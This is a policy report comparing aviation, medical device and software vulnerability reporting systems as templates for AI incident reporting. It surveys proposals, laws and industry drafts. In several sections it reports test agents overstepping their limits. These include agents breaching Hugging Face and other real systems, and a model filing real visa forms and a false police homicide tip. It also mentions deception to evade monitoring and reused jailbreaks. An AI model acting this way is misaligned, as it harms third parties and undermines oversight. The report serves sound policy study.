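# Aviation and Medical Device Reporting Systems as Models for AI Incident Reporting

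## Why AI governance writers look to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

AI incident reporting means collecting information about events in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. Companies, employees, users and bystanders can send reports, which may go to the company itself, a public database or a government agency. The practice is a few years old, and many proposals for organising it borrow from four older systems.

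The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary, confidential system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report unsafe events and hazards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents and recommends safety changes but cannot impose them. MAUDE is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of reports of medical device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Manufacturers send most of those reports because US law requires them to. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a software weakness privately to the software's maker and publishing it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Many published weaknesses get a number in a shared catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities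 and Exposures (CVE) list.

### The argument for borrowing

AI governance writers argue that AI developers and governments should copy these systems because testing before release misses some failures, and a failure at one company tends to recur at others. They say other industries reduced harm by collecting reports of what went wrong and sharing the lessons.

The premise about testing is the easiest to defend. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points to behaviour that emerges only after release, deliberate attacks, and uses that no tester anticipated. The evidence on recurrence is patchier. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) asserts that companies repeat the same mistakes but does not measure how often. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025)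 offers firmer evidence, noting that researchers have reused jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from one language model against many others.

The case for learning from these fields depends mostly on the claim that reporting reduced harm in them, which is also the hardest claim to show. McGregor credits much of aviation's safety to its shared records and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, a figure from an aviation blog. Aircraft and training also improved over those decades, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives a narrower example, covering one state and one year. New York State used its hospital reports to write new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003.

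*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a better estimate from a study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the laws deterred unsafe practices. If so, the result supports reporting as a way to hold companies responsible, but provides little evidence about whether companies learned from each other's reports.

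### Flaws, near misses and harm events

Wei and Heim distinguish the stages by which a flaw leads to harm. Suppose a company's AI agent has permission to delete records that it never needs to delete. The permission is a flaw, a condition that could lead to an incident whether or not one has happened. Once someone connects the agent to a live customer database, the flaw is exposed to the outside world. If the agent then issues a deletion command and an engineer stops it in time, the event is a near miss. If the records are lost and customers suffer, it is a harm event. "Incident" covers both near misses and harm events, though laws often define it more narrowly.

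Aviation defines "incident" and "accident" differently. McGregor explains that a cockpit fire the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but the same fire is an accident if it burns someone.

Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses outnumber harm events by up to 300 to 1. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI, and Wei and Heim use the hospital figures only as a reason to expect that AI near misses would be worth collecting.

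### Learning against accountability

People who made a mistake usually know the most about it, but they have little reason to describe it frankly to an agency that can fine them. This is the main design problem in incident reporting. Safety learning, which uses reports to prevent a recurrence, depends on candour, so designers of reporting systems for this purpose tend to promise confidentiality and no punishment. But holding someone accountable for an incident requires names, evidence and consequences.

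Wei and Heim find that systems serving both goals are rare because the goals require conflicting designs. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in lawsuits. Companies react similarly, and some may keep less detailed records if they expect a plaintiff to read them. Wei and Heim suggest building several systems with one goal each, such as a confidential channel for employees and a separate complaints channel that can trigger audits.

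But removing the threat of punishment does not by itself produce reports. Dixon and Frase compare two systems that covered New York hospitals over roughly the same years. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 from the state. The voluntary system asked only for events causing death or serious harm, which explains part of the gap, but a 60-fold difference is hard to explain by that narrower definition alone.

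Wei and Heim reached their conclusions by reviewing nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew up a framework from the literature on those industries and on AI governance, then picked reporting systems from each industry and classified them by it. The framework has seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, learning or accountability
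- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
- how far the risk has materialised, from flaw to harm event
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter is named openly, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing information, auditing or taking regulatory action

The framework draws on industries with robust reporting regimes, so it is poor evidence of how often such regimes fail. It was also developed without a cost-benefit analysis. It is useful mainly for showing how much the four models that AI governance writers favour differ from each other.

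| | ASRS | NTSB | MAUDE | Vulnerability disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Mainly accountability | Getting the flaw fixed |
| Reporter | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Transport operators | Mostly manufacturers | Mostly security researchers |
| Recipient | NASA | NTSB | FDA | The software's maker |
| Compulsion | Voluntary | Mandatory for serious accidents | Mandatory for manufacturers, voluntary for patients | Usually voluntary |
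| Confidentiality | Confidential, with names removed | Findings public | Reports public, without patients' names | Private until a fix or deadline |

NASA and the NTSB, which receive the reports in the two learning systems, have no regulatory power over the people who report to them. A proposal to model AI incident reporting on aviation therefore needs to specify which part of aviation it would copy.

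### From a public archive to a legal duty

McGregor presented the AI Incident Database in 2020 as a collective memory for the field. It opened with more than 1,000 press, trade and academic reports, grouped under numbered incidents. The searchable archive followed the aviation model, while the numbering followed the CVE list, which suited AI better than aviation did in one respect because it serves every industry that uses software. McGregor imagined, for example, that a product manager planning a recommender system for children would search the archive and find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos.

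The database recorded 362 new incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). But it relies heavily on what journalists happen to notice, whereas an NTSB file is based on flight data and an expert investigation. Wei and Heim conclude that the independent AI databases lack industry participation and often lack the information needed to learn from incidents.

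Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals outside the mandate could report voluntarily, and a citizen channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. A federal framework would set the minimum information required in every report, because US states had each adapted the same list of serious hospital events differently, which made national totals nearly useless. They also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

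Their case for mandatory reporting drew partly on car crash data. Between 2016 and 2021, the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that likely involved driver assistance. After it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in under two years. Investigating a crash takes far more work than logging one, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but the order clearly brought in data the regulator had not been collecting.

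Three months later the Federation of American Scientists published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that kept reporting voluntary. It called for Congress to create a national AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because NIST sets standards but has no enforcement role, it could receive reports as a neutral body, as NASA does for pilots. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and contributors might get earlier or fuller access to the data in return. Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They expected companies to report in order to gain public trust and favour with enforcement agencies, which looks optimistic given the New York hospital figures.

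Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report for a group convened at the request of California's governor. Like CSET, they favored combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, since some earlier systems had asked for so much that useful reports were hard to find. They also warned that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as it is for adverse reactions to vaccines. They cited an estimate that mandatory US cyber-incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years. An AI scheme should cost less, because the cyber scheme covers critical infrastructure nationwide, but reading and investigating reports accounts for most of the expense.

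The most demanding proposal came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) write a "national security case" before release. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, based on specific claims, such as that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software weaknesses. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, even if no one was hurt. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to change their procedures.

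Ortega's definition handles near misses well, but the justification for the proposal is weaker. Ortega argues that the incident regimes for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research are good templates for AI because all four could kill thousands of people within months. Similar stakes are a reason to want a strong regime, but they do not show that the same design will work. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, which could leave out incidents during testing. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing, with the institute alone counting nineteen such events.

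### What the law requires in December 2026

Legislators have meanwhile chosen mandatory reporting by companies, with thresholds much higher than Ortega's.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
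| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | Formally applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |

Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Reports normally go to the California Office of Emergency Services. New York's final text replaces an earlier definition, based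 on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, with California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York deadline and both states' start dates.

Article 73 covers "serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. As worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, it requires providers to report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The deadline runs from when they become aware of the incident, and they may file an incomplete report first. The two-day limit applies to infrastructure disruption and to widespread infringements of EU law. For AI medical devices, providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations under this article.

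It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include most of Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. Until those provisions apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

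The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. When the same company builds a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on, most reports now go to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

The duty on providers of general-purpose models is more certain, because the Omnibus did not change its start date. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the clause, which requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice supplies the operational detail. The European Commission has assured providers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance is much weaker than a promise not to penalise them.

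The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73, although these goals rarely coexist. The arrangements for learning from the reports are limited. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and no one has a mandate to consolidate them or share them publicly.

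### The missing near misses

Most of these triggers require harm to have happened. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured, SB 53's theft clause does not apply. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined SB 53 and the EU Act and found only one trigger that clearly applies without confirmed harm, SB 53's clause on deception. Even that clause applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

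Waiting for harm before requiring a report is a particular problem with AI because the developer often cannot see the harm. A company may find in its logs that a model helped someone with a chemical weapon, but it cannot find out what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues contrast waiting for harm with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They would make weapons assistance, stolen model weights and loss of control reportable in the same way.

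They also found no provision for combining small incidents. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of which might fall below the threshold for severe harm if assessed alone. EU financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine technical incidents that share a root cause.

Schwab and colleagues found the same two gaps across the jurisdictions they mapped, which include the EU but not the United States. Wei and Heim expect mandatory reporting to miss many useful lessons, because severe harm is rare and knowledge of flaws and near misses is spread among many people. They recommend adding voluntary channels. They regard ASRS as the gold standard for these, but doubt that AI companies would take part as airlines did.

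## Confidential reporting of near misses: the NASA model

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) exists because one airline did not share news of a near miss with others. In 1974 a US airline crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control, descended too soon and hit a mountain. NTSB investigators discovered that another airline's crew had misread the instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the same mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots. Linda Connell of NASA recounts in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that, after the investigation, government and industry agreed that the country needed a reporting system for near misses.

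The FAA launched its own reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and in 1976 the FAA signed an agreement under which NASA would collect the reports instead.

### One report, from cockpit to bulletin

In *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes filing a report about a flight in California. Accascina had clipped the corner of Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a major airport. The controller had said to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the transmission, and Accascina understood that the flight was cleared to enter.

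A pilot reporting a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the pilot filed on time. Analysts with aviation experience read the account, looking first for hazards that need urgent attention, and can phone the pilot if something is unclear. ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous because NASA needs to know who filed a report until analysts have had the chance to ask about it.

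The analysts then remove the names and other identifying details. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or to another organisation that can fix it. De-identified reports go into a database that anyone can search, and NASA reprints a selection in a bulletin called CALLBACK. Other pilots can learn from Accascina's report that "cleared" and "remain clear" are easy to confuse on a busy frequency.

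NASA does not demand fixes or check whether anyone made them. ASRS staff often say that the system "works through the good offices of others". Connell defends this restraint by arguing that even a subtle appearance of bias makes people less willing to report. But a well-documented hazard can therefore sit in the database for years if nobody with authority acts on it.

### The terms of the immunity

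Pilots get two protections. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence in an enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller who watched it on radar. For those cases its Advisory Circular 00-46 contains a promise not to fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

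- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows the pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned of it or should have.

The FAA waives only the penalty. It can still record the violation, and it cannot protect anyone from a private lawsuit. Accidents fall outside the programme, so a pilot who crashes gains nothing by filing. The immunity is therefore narrower than many comparisons with AI imply. It covers honest mistakes that hurt nobody, made by individuals with a clean recent record who report them quickly.

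### What the reports can show

By the early 2000s ASRS had accepted almost 580,000 reports and was receiving about 38,000 a year, according to Connell. These counts do not measure how often incidents occur. If reports of misheard clearances double, pilots may be mishearing more of them, or a bulletin may have reminded pilots to report. The immunity probably also skews the sample, since a pilot who has broken a rule gains more from filing than one who only saw something unusual.

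Measuring what share of events people report requires a separate count of the events. Researchers have done this for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions are reported to the FAA, through one main system and at least ten others. A similar estimate for misheard clearances seems very hard to make.

Chris Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting* uses an example from US railways to show how misleading the raw counts can be. Between 1997 and 2000, railway employees suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 reported injuries, or one death for every 284 injuries. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 reported injuries, or one for every 47. Contractors may have done more dangerous work, or they may have reported fewer of their injuries, but we cannot tell which from these figures.

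The usual argument for collecting near misses anyway is that they are so common. The hospital figures given earlier imply that a hospital examining only its worst cases would ignore nearly all of its evidence. Johnson cites an analysis of 1.5 million industrial incidents that found 600 events without visible damage for every serious injury.

Near misses are plentiful, but this helps only if they have the same causes as accidents, and the evidence on that is mixed. Preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry support the idea. But a researcher named Wright, who interviewed Scottish railway staff about their confidential reports, found that the mix of causes varied with severity. Wright compared near misses, such as a train sliding past a platform, with unsafe acts, such as a driver testing the brakes incorrectly. Technical faults made up about 21% of the causes of near misses but only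 1% of the causes of unsafe acts. For organisational and managerial problems, the figures were 30% and 54%. Both kinds of event are minor and the study included no accidents, so it casts doubt on the idea without testing it directly.

Johnson also objects that many reports only remind people of hazards they already understand and find hard to remove. One pilot told ASRS about landing with the wheels up because new noise-cancelling headphones had masked the warning horn. The pilot suggested taking off one earpiece before landing. A pilot writing to CHIRP, the British equivalent of ASRS, complained that flying with one ear uncovered was itself a risk. Both reports are useful, but neither pilot could redesign the headphones, and NASA cannot order a manufacturer to do it.

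These limitations don't make ASRS a poor investment. Johnson cites a cost of about $3 million a year for 30,000 reports, or $100 each, which is tiny compared with the cost of a crash. But because of these limitations, the number of reports is weak evidence of how much the reports improved flight safety.

### Copies outside the cockpit

When Connell wrote, seven other countries were running aviation reporting systems modeled on ASRS. In 2000, NASA agreed to build a version for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. A federal statute protected that version's data from discovery in lawsuits, an advantage few other copies would have. Another copy, a European network for sharing confidential aviation reports, opened in 1992 and closed in 1999 after parts of the industry withheld their support.

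NASA's reporting system for railways is a less encouraging precedent for AI than its aviation system. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) lets railway workers report near misses without punishment by their employer or the regulator. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads belonged to it in 2022, even though it had the same neutral agency, a similar form and decades of evidence from aviation. The largest freight companies promised to join after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, but then wanted to keep the power to punish some workers who reported. The unions replied that nobody would report on those terms.

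After the attacks of September 2001, ASRS received a growing number of security reports. NASA concluded that they were too sensitive to handle in the usual way and proposed a separate system with more extensive protections. Many of the AI incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 were also security incidents, and a detailed public account of how an agent broke into a server could help other attackers.

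### Pilots and AI companies

In 2023, Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed giving AI developers, designers and deployers incentives to report near misses, instead of relying on media reports. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, as in aviation.

The incentive to report is the hardest part of the NASA model to copy. Pilots file reports to protect their licences, so they have a personal reason to tell NASA things that their airline might prefer to keep quiet. AI engineers have no licence to protect, and the party at risk of a fine or a lawsuit is usually the company, so immunity for AI reports would mostly protect companies. In a comment on Accascina's essay, a reader named Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI developers such immunity after a summer of containment failures.

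*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Depending on how legislators drafted it, this protection could go well beyond what pilots get, since the FAA waives only its own penalties and only when there was no accident. A scheme closer to the aviation model would waive regulatory fines for promptly reported near misses and leave victims free to sue.

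Competition between AI companies is a further obstacle. Airlines also compete, but thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual test may identify the company to everyone in the field, however carefully an analyst edits it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier companies form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents among its members. Because members would pay for each other's accidents, they would have a financial reason to share what caused them, which would make de-identification less important, although the scheme would not make it easier.

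Aviation and rail workers also have unions that can negotiate the terms of reporting and defend members who report. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, technicians and its own staff. Few AI workers belong to a union, so an engineer who reported a near miss against the company's wishes would depend on whistleblower law and a manager's goodwill.

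AI also has no single workforce to enrol. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations. They also describe a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting channel for staff at frontier developers would miss most of the people who run such agents. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover them.

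GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, instead proposes compulsory reporting of near misses. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Kara would extend the duty to report to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, specify which data developers must preserve, and require follow-up on whether they fix the failures. The brief also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

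This differs greatly from ASRS, which is voluntary and leaves follow-up to others. Given how few railroads volunteered, mandatory reporting seems better for companies. But it needs a clear definition of a near miss, and a developer that fears penalties will read the definition narrowly. A safe harbour would have to serve the same purpose as the FAA's immunity, and so far it is only a proposal for a pilot programme.

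### SAFE, the industry's version

The most developed attempt to build an ASRS for AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, published the draft through the Linux Foundation on 4 August 2026, a week after the alliance formed. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names ASRS as an example to follow. Its drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, among others.

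Members would report any case in which an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if its model had treated a real server as a simulated one. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used.

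| | ASRS | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Member organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA | An exchange built around its members, with governments as "non-controlling observers" |
| Deadline | 10 days, to keep the immunity | 4 business days for a confidential report, 30 days for a preliminary public one where appropriate, 90 days for an update on fixes |
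| Protection from penalties | FAA waives its own penalties for eligible violations | None |
| Events with harm | Accidents excluded | Included |
| Public lessons | Open database and bulletin | Publication where appropriate |

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows ASRS, and compared the records of an agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. This mixes up two parts of aviation safety: ASRS collects what people noticed and chose to report, while flight recorders matter mostly in accident investigations. The evidence SAFE lists is the kind investigators use, and combining it with confidential reports could produce better data than ASRS gets. But SAFE also asks companies for far more revealing material than ASRS collects, and offers no legal protection in return. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence to get companies to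 contribute anyway.

Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but objects that no public body fills NASA's role in it. The organisations that write the categories and run the pilot will decide what counts as an incident, and outsiders will find those choices hard to change later. As a precedent, Accascina cites the management of internet domain names, where private coordination began in 1998 and took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy. Accascina proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company whose system failed should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

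The drafters recommend that no single vendor or industry segment control the findings. That would stop one company from dominating the exchange, but it would not give reporters a recipient with no commercial stake in the outcome, as NASA is for pilots.

Membership is a more immediate problem. The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Test agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had just broken into other organisations' systems. In early September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

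### What the US government asks for

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" agents. The guidance sets out ten practices, from technical controls to notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

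The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has explicitly or implicitly set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a hacker's hidden prompt. A control near-miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

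These definitions count an event as an incident earlier than the aviation ones do. An agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody has already caused a control incident, but would be a near miss by aviation's standards. The earlier threshold is sensible for AI because the developer often cannot see the harm. The weakness is that the practices are voluntary and carry no immunity. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

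### The visa forms and the police tip

Two episodes that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 show what a reporting channel could and could not have done. In one, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all, and the department processed none of them.

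In the other episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned logins, purchases and personal data but "did not rule out form submissions".

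Hardly anyone could have reported the tip. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked it as spam and that the department did not know about it until Anthropic got in touch on 7 October. Only Anthropic had the logs, and it did not detect the tip until late September. The police called the delay unacceptable, but roughly ten of the nearly twelve weeks passed before anyone knew there was something to report. SAFE's four-day deadline could have saved a week or so at the end. ASRS depends on someone noticing the incident. Accascina knew about the airspace violation soon enough to file promptly, but in an automated test there may be no one to notice.

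The visa applications better illustrate the value of early reporting. One was submitted in May and the other nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If an employee had spotted the May application and told colleagues, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the rest were submitted. A report to an outside body could also have prompted other developers to check whether their own test instructions covered web forms. Both would have required someone to look at the logs in May. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

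Immunity would probably have changed little. No engineer risked losing a licence, and Anthropic told the White House and each of the agencies involved without any promise of protection. The FAA's terms, if copied literally, might not have covered the episodes, because knowingly giving false information to the police or on a visa form can be a crime, and the FAA excludes crimes. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that exclusion applies when a model submits the form and no person intended it.

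## Reporting product faults: medical devices and software vulnerabilities

A pilot's report to NASA usually concerns one flight, but when an insulin pump stops without warning or a web server leaks passwords, every other copy of the product may have the same fault. The same is true of AI models, because millions of people may use the same one.

Medical device reporting and vulnerability disclosure both send reports to the product's maker or through it. This makes sense because the maker knows the product best and is usually the only one able to correct it, but it also leaves much of the information with a company that would rather not publicise the fault. To deal with this conflict, the FDA requires companies to report, while security researchers set a date on which they will publish the fault even if the company has not acted.

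### Who has to report a faulty device

US device makers have had to report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths since December 1984, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*. The current rules are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, and the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises them:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
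|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturers | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importers | Deaths, serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importers | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
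| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |

The threshold for reporting is low. A manufacturer must report when its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, though it may deny that the report is an admission. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. For example, if a pump stops but a nurse notices in time to prevent harm, the manufacturer has to tell the FDA. Most AI laws don't require such near-miss reports. Hospitals don't have to report these malfunctions either, but their staff and patients can do so voluntarily.

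The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year (*MDR Data Files*). Manufacturers send over 95% of them, according to a news report by Schneider (2025). The public can search the last ten years of reports in the FDA's MAUDE database. An entry names the product and its manufacturer, describes the event, and gives standard codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient. It may also record whether the manufacturer examined the device. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details.

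### Late, vague and missing reports

Underreporting has long been a complaint about the system. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals in 1990, so the share has probably risen since, but the FDA still warns of underreporting.

Many of the reports that do arrive are late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71.0% within the 30-day deadline, 4.5% between days 31 and 180, and 9.1% after day 180, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.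 Late reporting was more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%), according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025).

Some of the late reports may reflect companies correcting earlier failures to report. Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, enforcement improved the record, but the reports came too late to warn people who used the pumps in the meantime.

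The FDA also kept a large part of the record out of public view for two decades. Its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which began in 1997, let manufacturers send quarterly summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. The FDA says it did not publish these summaries because their format was incompatible with MAUDE. From 2017 it also required companion reports, which appeared in MAUDE and gave the number of events. It released the older files, with over six million records, only when it ended the programme in 2019.

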